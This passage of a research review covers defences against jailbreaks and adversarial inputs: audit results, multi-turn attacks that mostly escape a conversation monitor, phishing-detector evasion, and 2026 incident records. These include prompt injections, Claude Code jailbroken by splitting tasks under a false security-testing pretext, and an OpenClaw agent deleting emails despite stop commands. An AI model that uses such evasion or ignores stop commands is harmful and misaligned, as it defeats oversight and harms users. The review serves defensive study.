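- Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote.
- Semantic smoothing votes over rewritten copies, such as paraphrases and summaries.
- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.
- A sequential monitor reads a conversation after every turn and decides whether to stop it.

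The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The last column comes from a separate test with four-turn conversations, so it isn't comparable with the others.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter | Four turns, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 75.7 |
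| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 | 42.10 |

Without any defence, four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt, so nearly all the successful attacks were against Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. No defence lowered the mean success rate by more than three percentage points.

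SmoothLLM's assumption that changing a few characters disables a jailbreak did not hold for these attacks. Replacing 10% of the characters left the meaning intact, so the vote mostly repeated what the model would have done anyway. The attacks succeeded in 91 of 600 conversations with the defence and 80 of 600 without it, a difference that chance can easily explain.

Erase-and-Check failed in the way Pratap and colleagues had predicted. They erased up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt from the end (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens), and the success rate was 13.16% at all three limits. The erased versions of each prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, so erasing never uncovered a harmful request hidden in the full prompt. The largest limit was far above the 30 tokens in Kumar and colleagues' tests, which suggests the erasure budget was not the main problem.

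The uncertified defences failed for related reasons. Paraphrasing a fluent jailbreak keeps its intent. When self-denoised smoothing hid some of a prompt's tokens, the model could often reconstruct them, and therefore the attack, from the rest. This defence halved Granite 4.1's rate from 56% to 28%, the audit's clearest improvement, but Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36%. The perplexity test flagged none of 3,000 records because the prompts were as fluent as ordinary text. Its inventors had warned that it would not catch attacks written by people.

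Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of a model and a single-turn defence, attacks succeeded more often than without a defence. The largest rise in the success rate was for Phi-4, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03). However, chance alone would typically produce one or two results that strong in 30 comparisons.

The results for Erase-and-Check give another reason for doubt. The method can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek-R1's jailbreak success rate rose from 0% to 11% when the defence was used. Either the models answered differently from run to run or the implementation differed from the published method. The audit found some support for the second explanation, with 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 records in which every erased version was unsafe.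 If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the published method would have blocked all 91. The flat success rate is still consistent with a failed premise, but 13.16% is weak evidence of how well the published method would perform.

In the test with four-turn conversations, the attacker spread the request over several turns, each of which could look harmless. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these, or 12.1%, and in 15.1% of the conversations without a jailbreak. Its stopping rule is provably the quickest at detecting a change if the harmfulness scores start to rise when the attack begins, but in these conversations the scores hardly rose.

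The monitor's inventors reported a success rate of 93% on their own benchmark. They did not specify a stopping rule, so Pratap and colleagues chose one for the audit. The audit also did not run the same conversations without a monitor, so the 42.10% does not measure how much the monitor helped. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a certificate for whole conversations, which none of the prompt certificates above covers.

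The whole audit has three further limits. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers counted as jailbreaks, although three people checked some of its decisions. The audit used only 100 prompts, so a model that refused all of them could still have a true jailbreak rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defences. An attacker who did so would probably succeed more often, so the audit may understate the danger.

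### What safeguards achieve without a certificate

In the audit's single-turn tests, a model's own refusal training mattered more than any defence around it. Qwen 3.6 and OLMo 3.1 resisted attacks better without a defence than Granite 4.1 did with any of the five single-turn defences. But the prompts were public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse some of them. Refusal training also carried over poorly to conversations. Four-turn attacks succeeded between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time against the four models that had refused every single-turn prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst of all six models.

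Lin and colleagues compared certified and uncertified defences against automated attacks, using requests from AdvBench. The table gives the attacks' success rates against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the share of ordinary instructions that Vicuna followed correctly. For semantic smoothing and disrupt-and-rectify, the table shows the versions that learn which rewriting operation to use.

| Defence | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-3.5, PAIR | GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna, instructions followed |
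|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 56% | 64% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 42% | 64% | 37.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 24% | 38% | 35.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 34% | 56% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 8% | 40% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 12% | 31% | 36.7% |

Semantic smoothing has no certificate, but it did better than SmoothLLM against all three attacks and reduced usefulness much less. A certificate is therefore a poor predictor of how a defence performs when the certificate's premise doesn't hold. The perplexity filter is an extreme case of a defence that works against only one form of attack, since it stopped every GCG prompt on Vicuna but almost no PAIR prompts.

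Erase-and-Check did far better here than in the audit. It reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna from 98% to 6%, although PAIR's fluent prompts need not contain the original request in one piece. This may be partly because it blocks so many prompts. Vicuna followed only half as many ordinary instructions with Erase-and-Check in place. Kumar and colleagues found few false alarms, but they tested short harmless prompts with a filter trained on similar ones.

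Refusal training made a large difference in these tests too. Without an added defence, PAIR succeeded on 12% of requests to Llama 2 and 98% of requests to Vicuna. With SmoothLLM, it still succeeded on 52% of requests to Vicuna.

Both studies tested defences that work mainly on the prompt. Companies that offer models over the internet can also screen the answers and look for signs of abuse, but Pratap and colleagues deliberately left these measures out. Their attack success rates therefore apply to models that people run on their own machines, and may be too high for hosted services.

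Attackers who adapt to a defence are a harder test. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended model, its success rates rose only slightly, for example from 20% to 22% for disrupt-and-rectify on Vicuna. Nasr and colleagues' stronger adaptive attacks, however, broke most of the defences they tested. Erase-and-Check's certificate also holds against adaptive attackers. With the Llama 2 filter, the system will detect at least 92% of the AdvBench requests even if an attacker appends up to d tokens of their choice to each one.

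## What attackers of deployed systems have been observed to do

Researchers chose the attacks in the experiments described so far. Evidence about attacks on deployed systems comes from companies' logs, public incident records and surveys of the systems' operators. Most documented attackers used methods that took little effort, needed little knowledge of the model and did not try to keep their changes small. However, some people outside laboratories do use small perturbations, and the available records would miss many of these cases.

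### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company whose deep learning detector recognises such pages by their appearance. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to review.

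The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues took 100 of the rest, and two researchers noted how each one seemed to avoid detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts.

| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
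| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, which means many pages combined two or more tactics. Anyone with an image editor can make most of these changes in minutes, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

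The counts do not include the size of each change. A slight blur or a faint background pattern might be small in L2, but removing a logo is a larger change. If the logo covers 1% of a 224×224 screenshot and removing it changes each of its colour values by half the brightness range, the L2 size is about 19, more than six times the largest certified radius in the ImageNet results above.

The listed tactics are guesses about the attackers' intent. A scammer may have blurred a logo on purpose or may have copied a poor image. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attackers could confirm which. The researchers also had no access to the detector, so they could not check whether the blurred logo caused the detector's error.

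Accounts also differ on whether the pages evaded detection. Yuan and colleagues write that the pages bypassed the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues describe them as uncertain cases that went to manual review. The research organisation MITRE includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other parts of the system identified them as phishing.

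How the pages reached the researchers matters even more, because nobody would have sent a page for review if the detector had confidently labelled it harmless. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector would aim for that result, as Vo and colleagues did when they produced images that received certified wrong labels. The study therefore shows that crude tactics were common among pages the detector was unsure about, but not how common optimised attacks were among the pages that got through.

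### Which changes people notice

A phishing page also has to deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people in the United States and asked whether each page was genuine. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the pages from the security company's set. Attackers who use crude evasion may therefore deceive fewer people. However, the two sets came from different years and covered partly different brands, which could explain some of the gap.

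Yuan and colleagues also made four kinds of altered page that evaded a detector they had built. Participants recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but they recognised pages with a new background image no more often than ordinary phishing pages. A typing error changes few pixels and a new background changes many, so the size of the change was a poor predictor of whether people noticed it in this experiment. All participants knew the study was about phishing, and people are probably less alert in everyday life.

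### Filters with several layers

A deployed model is often one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which passes each event through four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn the filter's behaviour by sending it many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

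A spammer has to get past every layer of a spam filter. The filter's response is delayed and reflects several layers at once, so the spammer can't easily tell which change helped. This hinders the query-based attacks in the research literature. The layering also limits what a certificate for one model can establish about the whole filter. Research has mostly looked at models in isolation. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of these considered only deep learning.

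A 2021 contest gives some idea of how much effort evasion takes a skilled person. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 10%. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research blog, they could only submit pages and see the detectors' outputs, and each altered page had to look exactly the same on screen as the original.

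The winning team used 320 queries, or 32 per page. The third-place team used 608 but submitted first, while the winners submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that human time is a large part of the effort an attack takes, although researchers usually count only queries.

Because of the rule about appearance, every valid entry looked identical to the original page, so the distance between their screenshots was zero. The contestants changed only the page's code, which the detectors evidently read. A robustness certificate for the screenshot would have held at any radius without stopping any of the entries.

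### The search for adversarial examples in incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms caused by deployed AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for incidents that resulted from adversarial examples or attacks that compute gradients, and found none. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove attackers never compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. The paper considers blind changes the most practical attack, because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

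Whether attackers compute gradients doesn't determine whether their changes are small. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. If an intruder blindly shifts a few traffic features by less than the certified amount, the certificate still holds. Whether a certificate covers an attack depends on the kind and size of the change, and incident reports rarely give the size.

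A later study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), did find adversarial attacks in the database. It classified a small number of the cases, labelling five as traditional attacks and two as white-box adversarial attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. The white-box label describes the attacker's knowledge and general method but not the size of the perturbation, so it is unclear whether a certificate could have covered either attack.

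### Incidents in 2026

The database has grown quickly since that first search, and by November 2026 its numbering had passed 1,800. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the new entries by theme every three months. From February to July 2026 the database added 257 incidents, including 49 scams and 41 cases of political manipulation. In most of these, someone used AI to make a fake video, voice or picture to deceive people, so there was no model to attack.

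Atherton placed 16 incidents in the groups for cybersecurity, misuse of AI agents and adversarial activity. The table sorts 14 of them by what happened.

| What happened | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote text to steer a model | 4 | A message in Morse code led a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens |
| Criminals used AI as a tool against other targets | 4 | A group used Google's Gemini to create phishing sites |
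| Someone attacked software around a model | 2 | Malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw stole login details |
| Companies queried a model on a large scale to copy its abilities | 1 | Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through fraudulent accounts |
| An AI system or its user made a mistake, with no attacker | 3 | An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop |

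None of the 14 cases reportedly involved someone fooling a model by slightly altering an input it had handled correctly. The closest parallel is a petition in a Brazilian labour court that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. This is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material that a model will read while working for someone else. Like an adversarial example, it was meant to escape human notice, but because the writer hid the text, it could be of any length and contain anything.

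Some attackers evade a filter without altering the harmful content. One network of investment scams reportedly used cloaking on 15,500 web domains, showing a harmless page to visitors that looked like security scanners and the real scam to everyone else. The scanner then classifies the page it receives correctly, and any certificate for that classification is also correct. In another campaign, criminals sent phishing emails through Google, which made them hard for Gmail to block. Guardio, a security company, traced about 30,000 victims of that campaign.

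### MITRE's case studies

MITRE built ATLAS to record how attackers operate. EC-Council, a training company, counted 57 case studies in the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques and widened coverage of language models and agents.

MITRE (2024) includes realistic exercises by security teams as well as real attacks, so these numbers do not measure how often criminals attack AI systems. Several of the real attacks did not involve a model's predictions. In the ShadowRay case, attackers exploited weaknesses in Ray, a program for running AI workloads. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) likewise describes recent malicious attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the models.

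An attack on the software around an AI agent can change what the agent's model does. MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team mapped the steps of each attack to find the techniques attackers depend on most. A defender can use such a map to decide where to block an attack, and the best place may be the agent's permissions or the add-ons it accepts.

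The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and for incomplete coverage of attacks that combine text with images or exploit several agents working together. The reliance on documented attacks would leave out small perturbations of an agent's screen.

### Threat reports by AI companies

AI companies can inspect how people use their services, so they see attacks that never reach the news. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The group split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was carrying out defensive tests for a security firm.

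This attack jailbreaks the model by giving it a false context, and it resembles the long role-play prompts in public collections more than the short strings that certified defences can erase. A filter that checked each task for a harmful request might have found none. In one incident from the database, someone reportedly jailbroke Claude to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government.

Other company reports describe misuse without a jailbreak. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. The chatbot also writes political posts for legitimate users, and the harm came from how the operators used the output. A guarantee that similar prompts get similar answers would not have prevented this harm.

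### Small perturbations outside the laboratory

Artists make the most widespread use of small, computed changes to inputs. Glaze, a program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it online. It uses gradients to compute a change that is meant to make image generators trained on such pictures learn the wrong style. Artists have downloaded it millions of times.

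Glaze is therefore a large exception to the claim that gradient methods are used only in the laboratory. However, it has little bearing on the certificates discussed so far, because it limits the change by perceptual distance instead of an Lp norm and affects a model's training rather than the answers of a trained model.

People also alter images and videos to get past matching filters, which compare uploads with a list of banned material. The filter computes a short fingerprint of each upload that should stay nearly the same after minor edits. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, Facebook reported it had blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video. It said a group of people had worked together to upload copies edited to evade detection.

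Some of the copies were screen recordings, which differ greatly from the original in any Lp norm, while others may have differed only slightly. Much smaller changes can also evade detection. In a laboratory test, Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022, *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*) got more than 99.9% of images past fingerprint filters while keeping the content intact.

Researchers have also demonstrated a small change that defeats a deployed product. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, so the file could go to the wrong scanner. Google has since deployed a defence that the researchers developed. A certificate could in principle cover this attack, because it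 starts from an identifiable file and has an L0 size of 13. There was no sign that criminals had used the method.

Small perturbations can also mislead agents that read screens. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), Wu, Shah and colleagues made a barely visible change to one picture on a web page, such as a product photograph. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. In up to 67% of attempts, the agent pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

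This was also a demonstration, run on copies of websites in a test environment. The attacker's access is realistic, since anyone selling on a marketplace can upload a picture that other people's agents will see. A seller can also write instructions in the product description, which takes no optimisation. The incidents recorded in 2026 involve text of this kind.

### What practitioners report

Interviews and surveys can reveal incidents that companies never publish. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020). Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

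*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports an April to July 2023 survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. For attacks that practitioners had encountered, it cites the team's earlier survey of 139 people, which recorded cases of poisoning and of evasion, meaning inputs altered to mislead a trained model. This is some evidence that evasion happens without reaching public databases, but the label "evasion" is too broad to show whether the changes were small.

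The 2023 survey asked mainly what outsiders can reach. The percentages below are shares of all participants, some of whom skipped questions.

| Access for outsiders | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Can submit inputs and also inspect the model itself | 4.1% |
| Can submit inputs but not inspect the model | 34.6% |
| No queries allowed | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 queries | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |
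| 1,000 to 100,000 queries | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 queries, but limited | 1.1% |
| Unlimited queries | 15.6% |

Tests of certified defences usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In the study by Grosse and colleagues, this was realistic for about one system in 25. Many published query-based attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few participants reported. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more knowledge and access than they do in practice.

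A low limit on queries still allows attacks that need only a few. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, trying ten rotated and shifted versions of a picture was often enough to fool the classifier, and the winners of the phishing contest used 32 queries per page. An attacker may also prepare the attack on a different model. Almost half of the participants adapted models from third parties, and if such a model is public, an attacker can study a model closely related to the deployed one. Attacks prepared on another model do not always work on the deployed system, as the failed sticker attacks on commercial cars show.

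The survey relied on participants' descriptions of their own systems, mostly in Europe and North America, and Grosse and colleagues put its margin of error at about six percentage points. They did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots and agents, which any user can query and which were involved in most of the adversarial incidents of 2026.

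### Gaps in the records

Undetected attacks don't get reported, and small perturbations are more likely to go undetected than crude attacks because a picture that looks normal gives a moderator or customer no reason to complain. A filter that wrongly passes the picture also records no error. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, which lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards, both depend heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to learn of a $200,000 theft than of a spam message that reached an inbox.

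The numbers also depend on where editors look. Atherton warns that the groups in the roundups do not measure how often harms occur. For example, there is a cluster of entries about Kosovo because Atherton searched the country's local press for older cases. No comparable search for slightly altered inputs appears in the roundups, and such a search would need companies' logs rather than newspapers.

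Companies decide which of those logs to share. The security company in the phishing study remained anonymous, and the researchers who tested road signs on commercial cars could not name the exact models they used. A company may publish an attack it stopped but not one that succeeded. Its reports also cover only its own services, so they exclude what people do with models that run on their own machines.

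Even a complete record of attacks would cover only attackers who face today's defences. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. As long as blurring a logo is enough to evade detection, a phisher has no reason to optimise pixels, so the absence of optimised attacks is weak evidence of what would happen if blurring stopped working. Better defences against crude changes could therefore make small perturbations more common.

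Attackers who adapt do not necessarily move towards smaller changes, however. The public jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*, for example, grew longer. Prompt writers can add as much text as the system accepts, while someone who must keep a banned image recognisable has fewer options and more reason to try subtle edits. Those edits are also becoming easier to make. Glaze already lets artists compute a perturbation without knowing how it works, and a similar program for evading a filter would let people do so without the expertise that the contest winners needed.

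## Arguments over what a certificate is worth in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can challenge either the evidence or the premises that connect it to the conclusion. A robustness certificate is strong evidence because it is a proof, so most of the disagreement is about the premises, namely whether attackers make small changes and whether a stable output prevents harm.

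Mangal and colleagues give four main reasons for certifying small Lp balls:

- Robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses.
- It is a foundation for other kinds of robustness.
- Proofs end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it.
- Nobody can formally define "means the same to a person", so a proof needs a simpler set of changes.

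They concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that companies have not widely adopted certified defences.

### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Gilmer and colleagues object that the research assumes unrealistic attackers. They sort attackers by the limits they face:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an input and must alter it so that nobody can tell.
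- Content-preserving change: any alteration will do if the content survives, as with a pirated boxing match.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can make anything that seems genuine, such as a voicemail that secretly commands a voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can make anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker can make anything at all.

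They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed an attacker who is given a randomly chosen input and can change it only within a small Lp budget. This setup is closest to the first category, the only one for which they found no convincing real example.

The minimum-requirement argument is a reply to this objection. An attacker who can change anything can also make a small change, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against less restricted attackers. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that a model that withstands small changes will withstand those attackers, who have many other options.

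A missing certificate does not show that a model is vulnerable, because the certifier may have been too weak to find a proof. Only an actual adversarial example shows that, and concluding that the vulnerability is dangerous requires two further premises.

One assumption behind an Lp certificate is that the attacker can make the perturbations it covers. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Lp rules, besides being too strict, are too generous because they let the attacker set every input value. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set every pixel in the camera's image.

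The other is that the wrong output causes harm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars must already cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up. A car that handles a missing sign safely may also handle a misread one.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies do not need robust models. They examined eight attacks that others had described as practical or real, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. Robust models seemed most useful when attackers had already stolen data that revealed how the model worked, or when the company shipped the model to customers who could take it apart. Otherwise they recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining regularly and checking a random sample of predictions by hand.

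Their example of a shipped model is the antivirus program Cylance. Researchers found text that, when inserted into malicious files, made the program treat them as harmless. Robust training was one of the few workable remedies, but an Lp certificate would not have covered the insertions. Small-change robustness is therefore a minimum requirement for some systems, and a safety case has to explain why its system is one of them.

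### Small changes as a foundation

The claim that Lp robustness is a foundation holds for proof methods, which carry over to other kinds of perturbation, as the certificates for rotation angles show. In a safety case, however, each certificate is separate and has its own assumptions about the attacker.

Robustness itself carries over much less. The experiments on unseen attacks showed modest gains. Gilmer and colleagues ran a simple test on a digit classifier that had withstood all published L-infinity attacks of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing one line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six queries. The classifier had no certificate, so a certified model might do better, but the result is a reason not to treat robustness inside a ball as evidence of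 robustness outside it.

Goodfellow helped write both this critique and the 2014 paper that popularised small perturbations. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his 2014 co-authors meant Lp changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would generalise. The best solutions instead optimised the Lp measure directly and did not seem to help against other attackers. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such work can still be useful basic research.

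### What ending the cycle achieves

Certification ends the cycle of attack and repair for attackers whose perturbations stay within the certified radius. This matters in a safety case because a new attack can overturn evidence that earlier attacks failed to break the model, but it can't overturn a correct proof.

A proof no longer applies once the model changes. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining, for example every quarter, because attacks prepared on the old model may stop working. Each retrained model would need new certificates. Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly for models trained with it in mind, so the owner of an existing model may not be able to add it.

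Their point about meaning is harder to dispute, but it supports certifying against some precisely defined set of changes, which need not be an Lp ball. A defender who expects stickers, for example, can certify against patches.

### The cost in accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence which causes more errors on unaltered inputs should be assumed to make a system less secure. An attacker who can choose the input can use one that the model already gets wrong, without altering it, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. LipNeXt's ImageNet model for an L2 radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, so 59% of ordinary photographs would work for this attack.

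Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors in the same paper. He thinks the important factors are how often attackers are present and how easily they can find and repeat an error. He cites a comparison in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff and colleagues make a similar calculation. Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks, every attack fools the ordinary model, and all errors are equally bad. An ordinary model with accuracy A is right on A × (1 − p) of inputs. With A = 95% and p = 1%, that is 94.05%. A robust model that attacks do not affect must be at least that accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training.

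The same reasoning applies to the best smoothing result on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, which had 79% clean accuracy and 64% certified accuracy. A similar classifier without noise had 88.6%. If every attack stays within the radius, smoothing guarantees the better result only when

0.79 × (1 − p) + 0.64 × p > 0.886 × (1 − p),

which means that attacks must make up more than 13% of inputs. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.15%. Raff and colleagues give loan fraud as an example of such unequal costs, because a criminal can move the money out of reach. The case for a certified model thus depends heavily on two numbers that the certificate does not supply.

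Mangal and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy is not fundamental, but they acknowledge that a function that is both accurate and easy to certify may be hard to learn. A safety case concerns a particular model, so that model's measured accuracy matters more than what a future model might achieve.

### False assurance

Cullen, Montague and colleagues are more concerned about the people who rely on certificates. They fear "security theater", in which operators neglect other protections because they hear the word "guarantee". A certificate can also be valid when the label is wrong, and an operator may not know this.

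They also find that researchers give users little help in choosing a method. Papers rarely compare memory use, running time and scope for parallel computing in a way a company could apply to its own equipment. They suggest following the example of OpenDP, an open-source project for private data analysis whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it.

Cullen and colleagues argue that false confidence in a certificate could do more harm than the certificate does good. They are responding to the objection that any improvement in security is welcome, even if it is incomplete. They support this prediction about behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies can use as advertising. Few companies use certified defences, so there has been little opportunity to test it. A safety case could reduce this risk of false confidence by requiring the operator to write down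 each premise, though Cullen and colleagues note that smaller organisations might satisfy an auditor simply by recording certificates.

Mangal and colleagues give one reason to think that certificates can make a whole system safer. They cite research on camera-guided machines in which a more accurate vision model allowed stronger safety proofs. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. A robustness check might therefore help determine when a machine should rely on its vision model. But the link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can break it by producing certified wrong labels, as Vo and colleagues did.

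The two groups also disagree about what a missing certificate means. Cullen and colleagues say it is the only reliable information an operator can act on. Mangal and colleagues warn that a failed check guarantees nothing and that attackers can provoke failures to make the system less useful. An operator can reasonably send uncertified inputs to a person for review, but should not count them as detected attacks.

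### A supported claim and an unsupported one

Suppose a website uses a classifier to recognise prohibited images. Its staff take 1,000 such images at random from past uploads, and the classifier correctly recognises 640 of them with a certificate at an L2 radius of 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the true share at 60% or more with 95% confidence. The certificates then support this claim:

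> If someone takes random prohibited images from this source and changes each by an L2 distance of at most 1, the classifier will still recognise at least 60% of them on average.

The claim has three conditions:

1. Future prohibited images come from the same distribution as the test images.
2. The certifier is sound for the program in use, including its rounding and any resizing of images, and nobody has changed the model since the test.
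3. No change of that size turns a prohibited image into a permitted one.

A reader might take the same test to support a broader claim:

> The filter will stop at least 60% of attempts to upload disguised prohibited images.

To get from the first claim to the second, one must add this premise:

> Every attempt starts with a random image from the same source and changes it by an L2 distance of at most 1.

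The proof does not show that attackers will make only small changes or that they will upload random images, and both assumptions are doubtful. People who evade filters also crop pictures and film screens, which are much larger changes. They can also choose which image to upload. The 60% of images that are certified is an average over random images, and does not apply to someone who keeps trying different ones. Even if a person picks just three images at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one has no guarantee.

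The premise is easier to defend when something outside the model limits the attacker, as in Li's study of network intrusion, but the operator would still need evidence for the assumed 5% budget. Gilmer and colleagues also accept that Lp robustness could matter if a realistic case emerges, and they recommend studying that case empirically.

### Standards and official guidance

Official documents treat formal proofs as one kind of evidence among several. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. It presents them as a complement to other methods. An analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, so developers who follow the standard have no reason to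 report a failed proof as a vulnerability.

Under the standard, a developer who claims that a network's output is stable must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property to be proved. The property must hold over the whole stated range, not just for selected examples. For example, a picture of a car should keep its label under any rotation within 5 degrees. ISO/IEC warn that such a local guarantee does not extend to other pictures. Guarantees for all inputs are easier to define where each input has a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

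*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks and defences by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three types of defence against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs, and formal verification takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only certain operations. NIST calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, which Mangal and colleagues dispute. It considers designing models that are both accurate and resistant to evasion an open problem.

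The same document describes some real attacks that are very different from the ones these defences address. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people wearing masks or using pictures of someone else. NIST do not suggest that smoothing or formal verification would have stopped these attempts.

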